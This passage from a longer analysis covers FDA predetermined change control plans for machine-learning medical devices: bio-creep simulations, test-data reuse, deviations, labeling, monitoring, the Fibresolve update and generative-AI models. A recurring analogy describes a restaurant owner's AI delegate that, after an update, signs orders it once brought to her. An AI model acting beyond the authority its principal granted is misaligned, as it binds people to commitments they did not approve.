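Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied both problems together in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They were responding to the FDA's discussion paper of the same year, which gave no specific design for a protocol. They borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a series of new drugs can get steadily worse if each only has to be about as good as the one before.

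Their simulated device sorted patients into those with and without a condition. A new version was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and was no more than 5 points worse on the other. A device can get steadily worse under this rule, even though every update has to improve something. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25 points, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5 points. Both updates are acceptable, but together they leave the device 1.25 points worse on both measures.

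The study compared six policies. The simplest were to approve every update and to approve none. Two others used an ordinary test with a 5% error rate, one comparing each update with the last approved version and the other with the original.

The remaining two policies set a budget for errors. Both required a new version to pass tests against every version approved so far. The Bad Approval Count policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each proposal used part of this budget until its tests dropped out of the window. With an unlimited window, the budget would never be restored, and updates would eventually have almost no chance of approval.

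The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios policy gave the maker extra budget each time a version proved better than the last benchmark without being worse on either measure. Feng and colleagues didn't reward ordinary approvals, because a maker could have kept gaining budget by alternating between two versions that were each acceptable compared with the other.

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times, and the policies that used tests relied only on newly collected data. In one simulation, the maker proposed a long series of versions with alternating trade-offs like those above. In another, the maker's versions improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. In a third, the maker kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing supply of data, so most updates were real improvements. The table gives average results for sensitivity, and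 specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Steady improvement: average sensitivity during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve every update | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
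| Bad Approval Count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the simulation of gradual decline, testing against the last approved version let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by more than 7 points. Testing against the original version prevented most of this loss. But it did badly in the simulation with ups and downs, because the original version's sensitivity there was only about 70%. Almost any later version could beat that, including many that were worse than the one already in use. This policy led to about 42 approvals, and the device finished 5 points below its level under the stricter policies. The FDA's recommendation to make both comparisons fits these results.

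The last column shows how caution delays improvement. Every policy that allowed updates reached a final sensitivity of at least 95%, but those with tests took longer. Average sensitivity during the run was almost 10 points lower under the two budgeted policies than when the maker released everything at once. Testing accounts for most of that loss, since the ordinary tests alone lowered the average by about 8 points. The error budgets lowered it by only about 2 more.

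Feng and colleagues also simulated a maker whose every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both measures. Average sensitivity was 79.0% with automatic approval, 77.1% with a test against the last version, and about 75.5% with the error budgets. The paper's text reports a 4% gap in final performance between the ratios policy and the test against the last version, but its results table shows both finishing at 80.2%. They conclude that controlling errors need not greatly reduce how often good updates are approved. That seems fair for these simulations, but a maker with smaller data sets or rarer diseases could face longer delays.

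The two budgeted policies depended on the ranking of versions staying fairly stable. The error rates hardly changed if the performance of all versions rose and fell together. But when an inferior version could look better for a while and then fall behind again, the Bad Approval Count policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a device that never changed.

These policies also can't control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A PCCP doesn't quite provide this. When a maker later files a submission for another change, the FDA looks at how the device now performs, but it doesn't intend to review again whether the updates made under the plan were adequate.

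### Using the same test data again

Collecting new test data for every update is often impractical. If 5% of patients have a condition, a maker needs about 20,000 patients to find 1,000 positive cases, and clinicians may have to establish the correct diagnosis for each one. Makers therefore have a strong reason to reuse a test set.

A maker that reuses test data can learn from the results even if it never sees the cases. It can keep the kinds of change that passed and drop those that failed, slowly fitting its model to the peculiarities of one group of patients. The FDA asks makers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this, but lets them choose the method.

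*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents several methods for testing successive versions on the same data. Four of its six authors worked at the FDA. The methods start by limiting what the maker learns from each test to a yes or a no. The maker can still use each answer to choose its next version, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Over ten tests, that makes 1,023 possible versions, although the maker will build only ten of them. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,023 would limit each one's chance of passing by luck to about 1 in 20,000, which would block most good updates unless the test set were enormous.

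The methods in the paper recover some of the lost approvals. When a version passes, the simplest method moves its test's share of the permitted error to later tests, which makes them easier to pass. Another method also accounts for how similar successive versions are. If two versions make nearly the same predictions, the chance that at least one passes by luck is smaller than it would be for two unrelated models.

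The most elaborate method requires the maker to write down in advance exactly how it would update its model if it ignored all test results. The closer its real updates are to these hypothetical ones, the less correction they need. This gives a maker with a detailed retraining plan a practical reason to follow it.

Feng and colleagues simulated what happens without protection, using a maker that started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The maker proposed 50 changes, looking for ones that did well by chance on a test set of only 100 cases. With an ordinary test at a 10% error rate, at least one inferior version won approval in 75% of the runs. All the corrected methods kept that chance to about 10%. Performance was measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. With the ordinary test, the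 measured AUC had risen by at least 0.02 by the end, while the true AUC had fallen by an average of 0.025.

The methods differed in how many good updates they approved. In a second simulation, the maker retrained its model on new data and could run up to 15 tests on a set of 800 cases. The Bonferroni correction approved an average of two updates. Passing on unused error raised this to 4.5, accounting for similarity raised it to 5, and the method with a written retraining plan reached 5.5. The last method ended with an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under Bonferroni.

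The team then used records from intensive-care patients to train a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The test set held 500 hospital admissions, and the maker could again test 15 updates. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

All these methods also give the maker only a yes or a no, so it can't tell how far short a version fell or which patients it did poorly on. That makes the FDA's rule on repeating a failed test harder to apply, because showing that a failure had nothing to do with the plan may require someone to examine individual test cases. If developers learn what that person found, the test set becomes less reliable for testing later versions.

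### When the patients change

The methods for reusing test data assume that the test cases still represent the patients who will use the device. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows the patient population to change, but only by a limited amount from one period to the next.

The method chooses among approval strategies, from cautious ones that demand a lot of evidence to optimistic ones that approve quickly. It gives more weight to those that would have worked best on recent data. The device can also abstain, giving no prediction for a patient. Abstaining counts as a fixed loss, set lower than the loss from a badly misleading answer. If the population changes no faster than assumed, the device's expected average loss over the whole period can't exceed that fixed loss plus a small margin. In Feng's simulations and tests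 on real data, the method approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable and abstained more when performance often dropped.

This limit applies to the average, so a device could still do badly for a month if it did well in others. When the method is unsure about the available versions, it errs on the side of caution and gives no prediction for some patients, so their doctors have to manage without one.

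The method also needs the correct answer for every case it learns from. Feng therefore excludes devices that predict how much a treatment will help, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. The restaurant owner has a similar problem, because she sees the deal her delegate made but not the one another version would have made with the same supplier on the same day.

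## Releasing an update, telling users and handling departures from the plan

After a new version passes its tests, the maker must still check the whole change against its plan before releasing it to hospitals. The FDA provides a flowchart for this check, which has two questions: is the change on the plan's list, and has the maker followed the protocol's methods and met its specifications? If both answers are yes, the maker documents the change and its analysis and releases the new version.

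In the FDA's ventilator software example, the maker collects new data on patients with the condition named in its plan, retrains the model, and checks its recommendations against patients' outcomes, including harm from inaccurate settings. The results meet the acceptance criteria, so the maker revises the labeling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and releases the new version.

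### When the maker can't follow the protocol

In a second version of the example, the maker retrains the model for the same patients but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The change would still require a new submission, even though it is on the list and the FDA mentions no bad result.

The FDA doesn't describe the two reference standards, but suppose the protocol judged each recommendation by the oxygen in the patient's blood an hour later. If the hospitals didn't measure this consistently, the maker might instead ask a panel of specialists which settings they would have chosen. A model could agree with the specialists 95% of the time and still leave some patients short of oxygen, because the specialists may be wrong about those patients too. The FDA accepted the original criterion as a limit on one kind of error, and the same figure could mean something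 different under the new standard. The specialists' judgment might be the better standard, but nobody outside the company would have assessed it.

If either answer in the flowchart is no, the maker reviews its Impact Assessment to see whether the change introduces or significantly alters any measures for reducing risk. It then applies the ordinary legal tests for changes to a device. An unlisted change may be too minor to need a submission, but a listed change that departs from the protocol will probably need one. This is because a plan contains only changes that would generally need a submission without it.

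The FDA leaves room for a maker to conclude that a departure from its plan isn't significant, but strongly encourages it to talk to the agency's reviewers first. Brown and Szewczyk overstate the rule when they write in their summary that deviations still require a new submission, although they later say "in most cases."

The new submission can ask the FDA to authorize the changed device, a changed plan, or both. FDA officials explained in their 2025 webinar that a plan can be used only with the version of the device it was authorized with. After a significant change outside the plan, the maker therefore has to establish the plan again for the changed device.

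The feeding-tube reader shows why this is sensible. If the FDA authorized its maker to add the pneumothorax detector, retraining the feeding-tube model could delay X-rays that show collapsed lungs, a risk the old plan did not address.

### Deviations and their consequences

The FDA considers it a deviation if a maker doesn't or can't follow its plan. Its examples include failures in data management or retraining and failure to meet the acceptance criteria. Taken literally, this would make every failed test a deviation, even when the maker records the failure and withholds the new version, as the FDA wants the maker's protocol to require. The definition makes more sense alongside the legal consequences. These mainly matter when a maker puts the device on the market, so a maker that finds a problem and withholds the update shouldn't have much to fear.

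If the maker releases the version anyway, the device is generally both adulterated and misbranded under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because it has been changed without the required authorization. These are legal categories, so the device needn't be contaminated or have a false label. The Act prohibits makers from introducing such a device into interstate commerce, and the FDA can take measures such as seizing devices or seeking an injunction, a court order to stop the maker. The agency says it may act "where appropriate," so a deviation won't necessarily lead to either.

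Choosing not to use a plan isn't a deviation. A maker may never make a listed change, or it may file a new submission for that change instead. The ventilator maker could do that and let the FDA judge its new reference standard. Changes that never needed a submission aren't deviations either.

An advance authorization for an AI delegate would need to make a similar distinction. The provider can skip an update that the restaurant owner has agreed to without exceeding the authority she gave it, but it does exceed that authority if it installs the update after replacing her trial negotiations with easier ones.

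### Who keeps the evidence

The maker keeps its evidence for each update in its quality system, the procedures and records it uses to control how it designs, tests and produces devices. FDA inspectors can examine these records, but the maker can release the update without waiting for an inspection.

When the FDA wrote its guidance, makers had to keep such records for the expected life of the device or for two years after release, whichever was longer. On February 2, 2026, a new rule replaced most of the old quality regulation with an international standard, ISO 13485. The agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar as a whole.

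The FDA relies on the maker's quality system, so serious problems with that system can prevent the agency from authorizing a plan. It must refuse a plan in a PMA application if it finds that the maker's production methods or controls don't meet the quality requirements. On the 510(k) route, it can withhold clearance for such a failure only if the failure is substantially likely to present a serious risk to human health.

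If the maker later wants a change that its plan doesn't cover, it files a new submission, which summarizes the updates already made so that the FDA can understand how the device now works and performs. The agency doesn't intend to re-review updates that followed the plan, so it may not notice if the maker misjudged an earlier test. For example, the summary might show good current performance but omit that the maker had dropped difficult cases from the test set.

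Once the FDA clears an updated device through a later 510(k) submission, competitors can also use that version as a predicate, meaning a device they compare their own products with. The agency will have considered the device's current performance by then, but it won't necessarily have examined the evidence for each update.

### Why changing the plan needs a new submission

A plan would offer little protection if the maker could rewrite it after a failed test. For example, if a new version of the intensive-care monitor lost 4 points of sensitivity when the plan allowed a loss of 3, the maker could raise the limit to 5 and release that version.

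The FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission because they will generally have a significant effect on the device's safety or effectiveness. It treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, like its sensors or software, so changing the plan can count as changing the device even if the current software stays the same.

The submission may be simpler than the original. The maker can refer to earlier filings for anything that hasn't changed, and the FDA recommends including a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a marked-up copy of the plan. If the device is much the same as before, the agency will focus on the plan. Some makers of 510(k) devices can use a special 510(k), a route for changes to their own devices that can be evaluated with well-established methods.

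The ventilator maker could amend its plan to get its new reference standard authorized for later rounds of retraining as well. The FDA's authorization letter identifies each plan by title and version number, so it is easier to determine afterward which rules the maker had to follow.

### What users learn about an update

Clinicians may have learned when to trust the old version and when to check it more carefully. After an update, that experience can mislead them unless they know what has changed.

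The FDA recommends that the labeling, which includes the instructions for use, state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized PCCP. Users should know that they may have to install updates, and that an update may affect the device's performance, inputs or use. As the maker releases updates, it should add:

- a description of what changed, with a summary of the device's current performance and the data behind the change;
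- an explanation of how it made the change;
- a description of how it informs users of changes, such as through new instructions or a version history.

The labeling should match the version that each user has. A hospital with a locally tuned ventilator model needs information about that model, which may perform differently from the standard version. The FDA advises makers not to describe updates they haven't yet released. If a label claims that the device includes a change when it doesn't, that may be enough to make the device misbranded.

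The public summary of the device should also describe the planned changes, how the maker will test them, the performance they must reach, and how users will hear about them. Makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a hospital may learn that each update has to pass a test without learning enough to judge whether the test is good.

The FDA asks makers to consider further protections, including whether users can read the new labeling before they install an update, whether they can decline the update, and how they will see which version produced a particular result. It also asks whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. For example, the skin-lesion program might have found nothing suspicious in a photograph taken in March, but a version released in June would flag it. Unless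 someone analyzes the old photograph again, the patient may have no reason to return.

These questions don't apply to every device, and the guidance doesn't require makers to offer any of these options. Users may therefore receive notice of an update without having any choice about it.

### Monitoring and returning to an earlier version

Even a good test before release can miss problems that appear only in hospitals. The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates. It asks how they will track adverse events, such as injuries, for each version, detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and track diagnostic errors that don't count as adverse events. If the feeding-tube reader misses a misplaced tube and a radiologist finds it in time, the patient may be unharmed, but a rise in such misses after an update would be an early warning.

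An update to reusable equipment could interfere with a safety feature such as an alarm. The FDA wants the maker to explain how it will check that these features still work after installation.

Monitoring is harder when a maker tunes devices locally. One hospital may treat too few patients with a rare condition to reveal a problem, and pooling results across hospitals may hide the problem if the hospitals use different models. The FDA accepts that monitoring may differ between local and global updates, and between automatic and manual ones, but it doesn't set a standard schedule or threshold.

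Some commenters on the draft guidance asked for clarification about monitoring under a plan, according to the FDA webinar. The FDA is still considering how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. It invited comments on this in August 2026, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback to Inform Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026).

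Section 515C lets the FDA require notice when a device doesn't function as intended under its plan. This power is separate from makers' general duty to report deaths and serious injuries, and it could apply before anyone is hurt. For example, the agency could insist that the plan for the intensive-care monitor require notice if false alarms rise after an update meant to reduce them. But notice is required only if the FDA makes it a condition of the plan, and the guidance doesn't specify who should receive it or how quickly.

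If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the maker may want to return devices to an earlier version. Brown and Szewczyk say a protocol should include criteria for doing this. The FDA asks only whether the maker will have such criteria or a plan for going back, "if applicable." Setting the criteria in advance would help, because a maker that has just announced an improvement may be reluctant to withdraw it.

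Restoring an earlier version also has risks. If the ventilator maker withdrew its retrained model, patients with the particular condition would again depend on a model trained with too little data about them. The maker would have to compare that risk with the harm from the new version, and a different earlier version might be safer than the one just before the update. Restoring old software also does not reverse what the new version has already done. If the provider restored the restaurant owner's old delegate, the delegate would ask her about the next self-renewing order, but she might still be bound by the orders that the new version had signed.

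## How the plans have been used

Few AI devices have an authorized PCCP. Patryk Dabek and colleagues searched FDA databases for a 2026 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. They found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the agency authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

*AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release, reports that the FDA authorized more than 1,500 AI devices between 1995 and June 2026. The 43 plans would cover fewer than 3% of them. That figure somewhat understates makers' use of the plans, because hundreds of those devices reached the market before Section 515C became law at the end of 2022, and the 43 don't include any plans from 2026.

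### Why the counts differ

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) identifies plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%, based on the FDA's public summaries. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data through April 2026, lists 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

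These numbers are hard to reconcile. The 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 radiology plans from 2025 total 50, already more than Dabek's team found in all fields over three years. The study of 2024 devices also reports 15 radiology plans for that year alone, but the preprint has only 12 for all years before 2025.

The FDA's database records whether a device has an authorized plan, but for nine of the 34 radiology devices, its entry didn't match the device's own summary. A count based on the database alone could therefore be too low. The preprint's researchers checked the summaries and found 55 AI devices with plans across all medical fields. Even if all 55 dated from 2023 to 2025, they would be only about 7% of the 794 devices. The researchers also found 115 plans for devices without AI, so most plans aren't for AI devices.

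Use of the plans may also differ by type of device. In the study of devices from 2024, 12% of radiology devices had a plan, compared with 30% of the others. But the study included only 43 non-radiology devices, and its count of plans looks high.

### What outsiders can learn about a plan

Dabek's team also checked what public information was available about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a user notification plan for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. Parts missing from the public information may still be in the full plan, since the FDA reviews much more than it publishes.

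The public descriptions averaged 5 on the preprint's scale of 0 to 8. MammoScreen BD, which assesses breast density on mammograms, scored highest. Its summary describes the planned changes and their tests, and says that the maker will monitor hospitals after release. At the other extreme, a summary for Acorn 3D, which makes three-dimensional models from scans, didn't describe the plan at all. According to the preprint's abstract, continuous monitoring was absent from the public summaries, but three devices, including MammoScreen BD, received credit for it in the preprint's scoring.

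### Why so few makers have one

Plans are optional, which explains how use can be low but not why most makers do without one.

One possible reason is that a maker has to specify changes before it knows which ones it will want. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, a paper on European device law, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes when they apply. That fits how the plans work, but it doesn't show how many makers have decided against a plan for this reason.

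Makers may also be unsure what the FDA will accept, as *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests, though its researchers only read FDA summaries and didn't question any makers. *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, in the trade publication Citeline, also suggests that companies may wait and see. The rise in radiology plans in 2025, just after the final guidance, is consistent with uncertainty having held makers back. But the FDA also cleared more radiology AI submissions that year (253, up from 183), and fewer than one in ten came with a plan.

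Another guess is that a plan often saves too little time. In 2024, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear an AI device by the 510(k) route. A maker that expects one large update in the next three years might reasonably prefer to finish the update and wait five months for a decision.

According to Eglovitch, Dabek's team concluded that the barriers remain "unidentified." The team did find the process generally accessible to makers with differing levels of experience, which suggests that it isn't manageable only for experienced applicants. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to ask makers that considered a plan and decided against it why they did so.

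Dabek's team also called low use of the plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, though that depends on what makers do with their plans.

### The Fibresolve update

Imvaria's Fibresolve is a useful case because the original test, the plan and the test of a new version are all public. The software reads chest CT scans of patients who may have an interstitial lung disease, one of more than 200 conditions that affect lung tissue. It reports either that a scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs, or that the result is inconclusive. Specialists consider this result before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy.

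The FDA authorized the original version in 2024 after a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Imvaria had to show that the software's specificity was above 80% and that its sensitivity was not inferior to that of five experts. The FDA objected to this combination in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. The experts followed strict criteria, so they caught only 13% of IPF cases but had a specificity of 96%. The software could beat their sensitivity by flagging more patients, because its specificity only had to exceed 80%. It reached 41% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The FDA still saw a "small probable benefit" in the evidence as a whole. It also required a further study using modern scans, because those in the test dated from 2005 to 2018.

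The FDA cleared Imvaria's plan on November 7, 2025. The FDA (2025) summary lists three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs, which could include age, sex and lung-function tests. The software must still use the CT scan, and its indications for use stay the same. Imvaria has to test each change with statistical methods like those it used for the original version, and performance must be non-inferior.

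Imvaria then reported on a second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The paper dates the plan to the original authorization, but the FDA's 2025 summary is probably right in describing it as a later addition to the original device. The plan lists the same kinds of patient data that version 2 uses, so Imvaria may have had that version in mind when writing it. That would have made the plan much easier to write than one for a model nobody had thought of yet.

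Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that uses the CT scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these data are missing, the software uses the original model alone. Imvaria trained both models on the same group of patients, none of whom were in the test set. The extra data were available for 63% of the training cases.

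Imvaria tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. The last two rows of the table cover the 137 patients whose scans had slices thin enough for the device's approved use.

| Result | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: IPF cases found, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| All patients: false positives, out of 217 | 29 | 26 |
| Thin-slice scans: IPF cases found, out of 40 | 22 | 23 |
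| Thin-slice scans: false positives, out of 97 | 17 | 15 |

Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to +3.7). The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on each measure, but version 2 would also have passed if the limit had been 3 points.

That doesn't show that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right on eight of those. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, which would suggest no difference, but that value fits a test of how many patients each version flagged (63 for both) rather than how often each was right.

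The 10-point margin deserves more attention than the result, because a version that really had lost 10 points would miss about a quarter of the IPF cases that the original detects. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based the margin on the lower confidence limit for the original version's sensitivity, which was 31%, compared with a measured value of 41%. Setting the margin this way also permits a larger loss when the original test is smaller, because fewer patients mean a wider confidence interval. The restaurant owner would make the same mistake if she watched her delegate handle only a few orders and then, because she was unsure how good it was, allowed its replacements to be much worse.

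As another safeguard, the plan required version 2 to meet the original study's standards. According to the paper, these were sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, although the FDA's account of the original study lists the comparison with experts instead of the 30% figure. Version 2 exceeded both thresholds on the full set of patients. On the thin-slice scans, which are the ones it is supposed to read, its specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval extended down to 76%, so the test couldn't confirm that its specificity exceeds 80% on those scans. The original version had the same weakness.

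Reusing the same patients made the comparison between versions more precise, but it didn't address the FDA's concern about old scans. According to the paper, the study also isn't an independent validation. The extra data didn't help with the hardest patients, those whose lung function was still good. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases in that group.

The FDA advises testing each change separately, but version 2 changes the architecture and the inputs together, so the results don't show which change helped. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that isolating the effect of each added input would require more model configurations than the two specified under the plan.

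The people who ran the study had an interest in the result because they developed Fibresolve, and one of them, Joshua Reicher, is Imvaria's chief executive. They argue that improvements could take years to reach clinics under the old rules. The original authorization took about a year and a half, but the FDA cleared the submission containing the plan in 130 days, according to its database. A submission for version 2 might also have taken about 130 days.

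It isn't clear whether doctors are using version 2 yet. AccessGUDID (2026), a public register of devices, listed Fibresolve version 1.0 as on sale in April 2026, three months before the study came out.

### From authorized plans to patients

Dabek's letter, the preprint and the study of 2024 devices all count authorized plans, not the updates that makers have released under them, so a maker that has released ten updates looks the same as one that has released none. The figures also don't show how often makers departed from their plans or returned devices to an earlier version. Much of that information would be in the makers' quality records, which the public can't see.

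Recall data don't show how well updates made under the plans have worked. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recall events, and about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization. But few AI devices had plans by then, and the figures don't separate faults introduced by updates from faults present from the start.

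*AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse event reports can't capture a gradual loss of performance, even one that builds up over several updates, because such a loss isn't a reportable event.

Even an update that works as planned may not help patients. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues suggest that an earlier indication of IPF could shorten it. This could plausibly help patients, since treatment can slow the disease. But they compared the software's answers with diagnoses that doctors had already made, so no patient's care depended on version 2. A false positive could also delay the right treatment for another lung disease. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that most of these devices, with or without a plan, lack such testing.

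Hospitals could test the Fibresolve update by randomly assigning patients to one version or the other, then comparing how long diagnosis took, how many patients needed biopsies and how many got the wrong treatment. But the two versions gave different answers for only about one patient in 30, so the trial would have to be very large to detect any difference in patients' health.

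## When an outside supplier changes the underlying model

Imvaria built both versions of Fibresolve, so it knew what had changed and could test the new version before any hospital used it. A company that builds a medical device on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, may not know what changed or be able to test the new version first. The supplier can change the model on its own schedule, and the device maker may know little about how the supplier trained it.

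So far this is mainly a problem for future devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, describes an apparent exception. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, includes a large language model that works under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a device that uses generative AI, since Innolitics describes a fixed protocol operating behind UpDoc's conversation.

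More ambitious products are in development. In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to at least two tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That status can speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

### Why the changes are hard to list

Suppose a company sells a symptom checker built on a rented foundation model. Its advice depends on several parts, and a change to any one of them can alter what patients read:

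- The foundation model writes the answers. A new version might write shorter ones and leave out a warning.
- The prompt contains standing instructions for the model. If the maker adds an instruction to be reassuring, the symptom checker may send fewer people to the hospital.
- Retrieval software finds documents, such as treatment guidelines, for the model to use. A new document collection can change the advice even if the model stays the same.
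- Guardrails block unsafe answers. A stricter filter might also block a useful answer about an overdose.
- Orchestration software coordinates the other parts. A fault there could drop the patient's earlier message about an allergy.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the FDA's thinking, lists all these sources of change and adds the user interface.

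The maker can't list every input or output either. The feeding-tube reader takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, but a patient can type anything into the symptom checker and may get different answers to the same question. The maker also can't describe a change that its supplier hasn't announced. It could write that the supplier will replace the model with a newer one, but that would tell a reviewer little more than "improve the alarm algorithm" does. The FDA accepts that PCCPs may help with some changes to generative AI but, as Hall Render reports, recognizes that makers may find it hard to specify such changes fully in advance.

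Faults are also harder to trace. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that makers may struggle to tell whether their own device caused an error when they know little about the model inside it. If the symptom checker starts recommending wrong doses, its maker may not know whether to rewrite the prompt or call the supplier.

The restaurant owner's delegate could easily be set up the same way. If its provider rents the model, the supplier could change how the delegate negotiates without the provider doing anything, and possibly without the provider knowing.

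### A discussion paper, not a policy

On August 18, 2026, the FDA addressed these problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

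Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the approach would require new statutes. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts that it almost certainly would. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) argues that the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes and that only the controls after sale may need new powers. Lenz's view seems more convincing for planned updates, because Section 515C already lets the FDA authorize a PCCP for any type of device.

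The FDA's comment period closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments and describes their advice as widely varied. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators discussed frameworks for generative AI at an industry conference in Boston. On November 3, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) described the agency as planning to develop a policy. Mondaq reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA center that wrote the paper, had already told the news outlet STAT that the goal was "formal policy guidance."

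The FDA could take a long time to issue guidance on changing foundation models. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to guidance only years later. But the agency authorized the first PCCPs in 2020, before Congress passed Section 515C. It could similarly decide how to handle changing foundation models in individual devices before it issues guidance.

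Companies differ over how much they need guidance. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes one of the two X-ray tools, told MedTech Dive that guidance would be helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies are staying with products the FDA doesn't regulate because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

### How an update can change the risk

The FDA suggests judging the risk of a generative AI function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving information without steering the user, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

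Innolitics reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room is high risk, even though the software only provides information. When software acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

An update can move a device along the first scale without changing its stated purpose. Suppose the old symptom checker listed possible causes of chest pain and explained when to seek help. After the supplier's update, it tells a patient with chest pain, "This is probably heartburn. Take an antacid." The checker now directs patients, much as the restaurant owner's new delegate started signing orders that the old one would have brought to her. The FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such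 an answer less directive. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can start with general information and end with instructions.

A maker can use the scales in this way only if it can tell where a device falls on them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation-model suppliers, supports the two scales but argues that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, and it fears that a small difference in placement could lead to very different requirements. For a device that changes often, an update that made the wording slightly firmer could then be expensive.

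The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA is concerned that patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber would look at what happens between the answer and the decision, so a tool that suggests questions for a future appointment would count as less risky than one that recommends changing a dose today. That distinction is reasonable, but an update can remove it if the first tool starts recommending doses as well.

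### Examining a device like a clinician

Nobody can test a medical AI on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modeled on the way doctors qualify. New doctors take exams that test their knowledge and reasoning rather than every possible case, and then work under other doctors' supervision.

The first stage for a device would be benchmarking, which means testing it on a large set of prepared cases without involving patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might include. For the symptom checker, they could include:

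- recognizing an emergency that becomes apparent halfway through a conversation;
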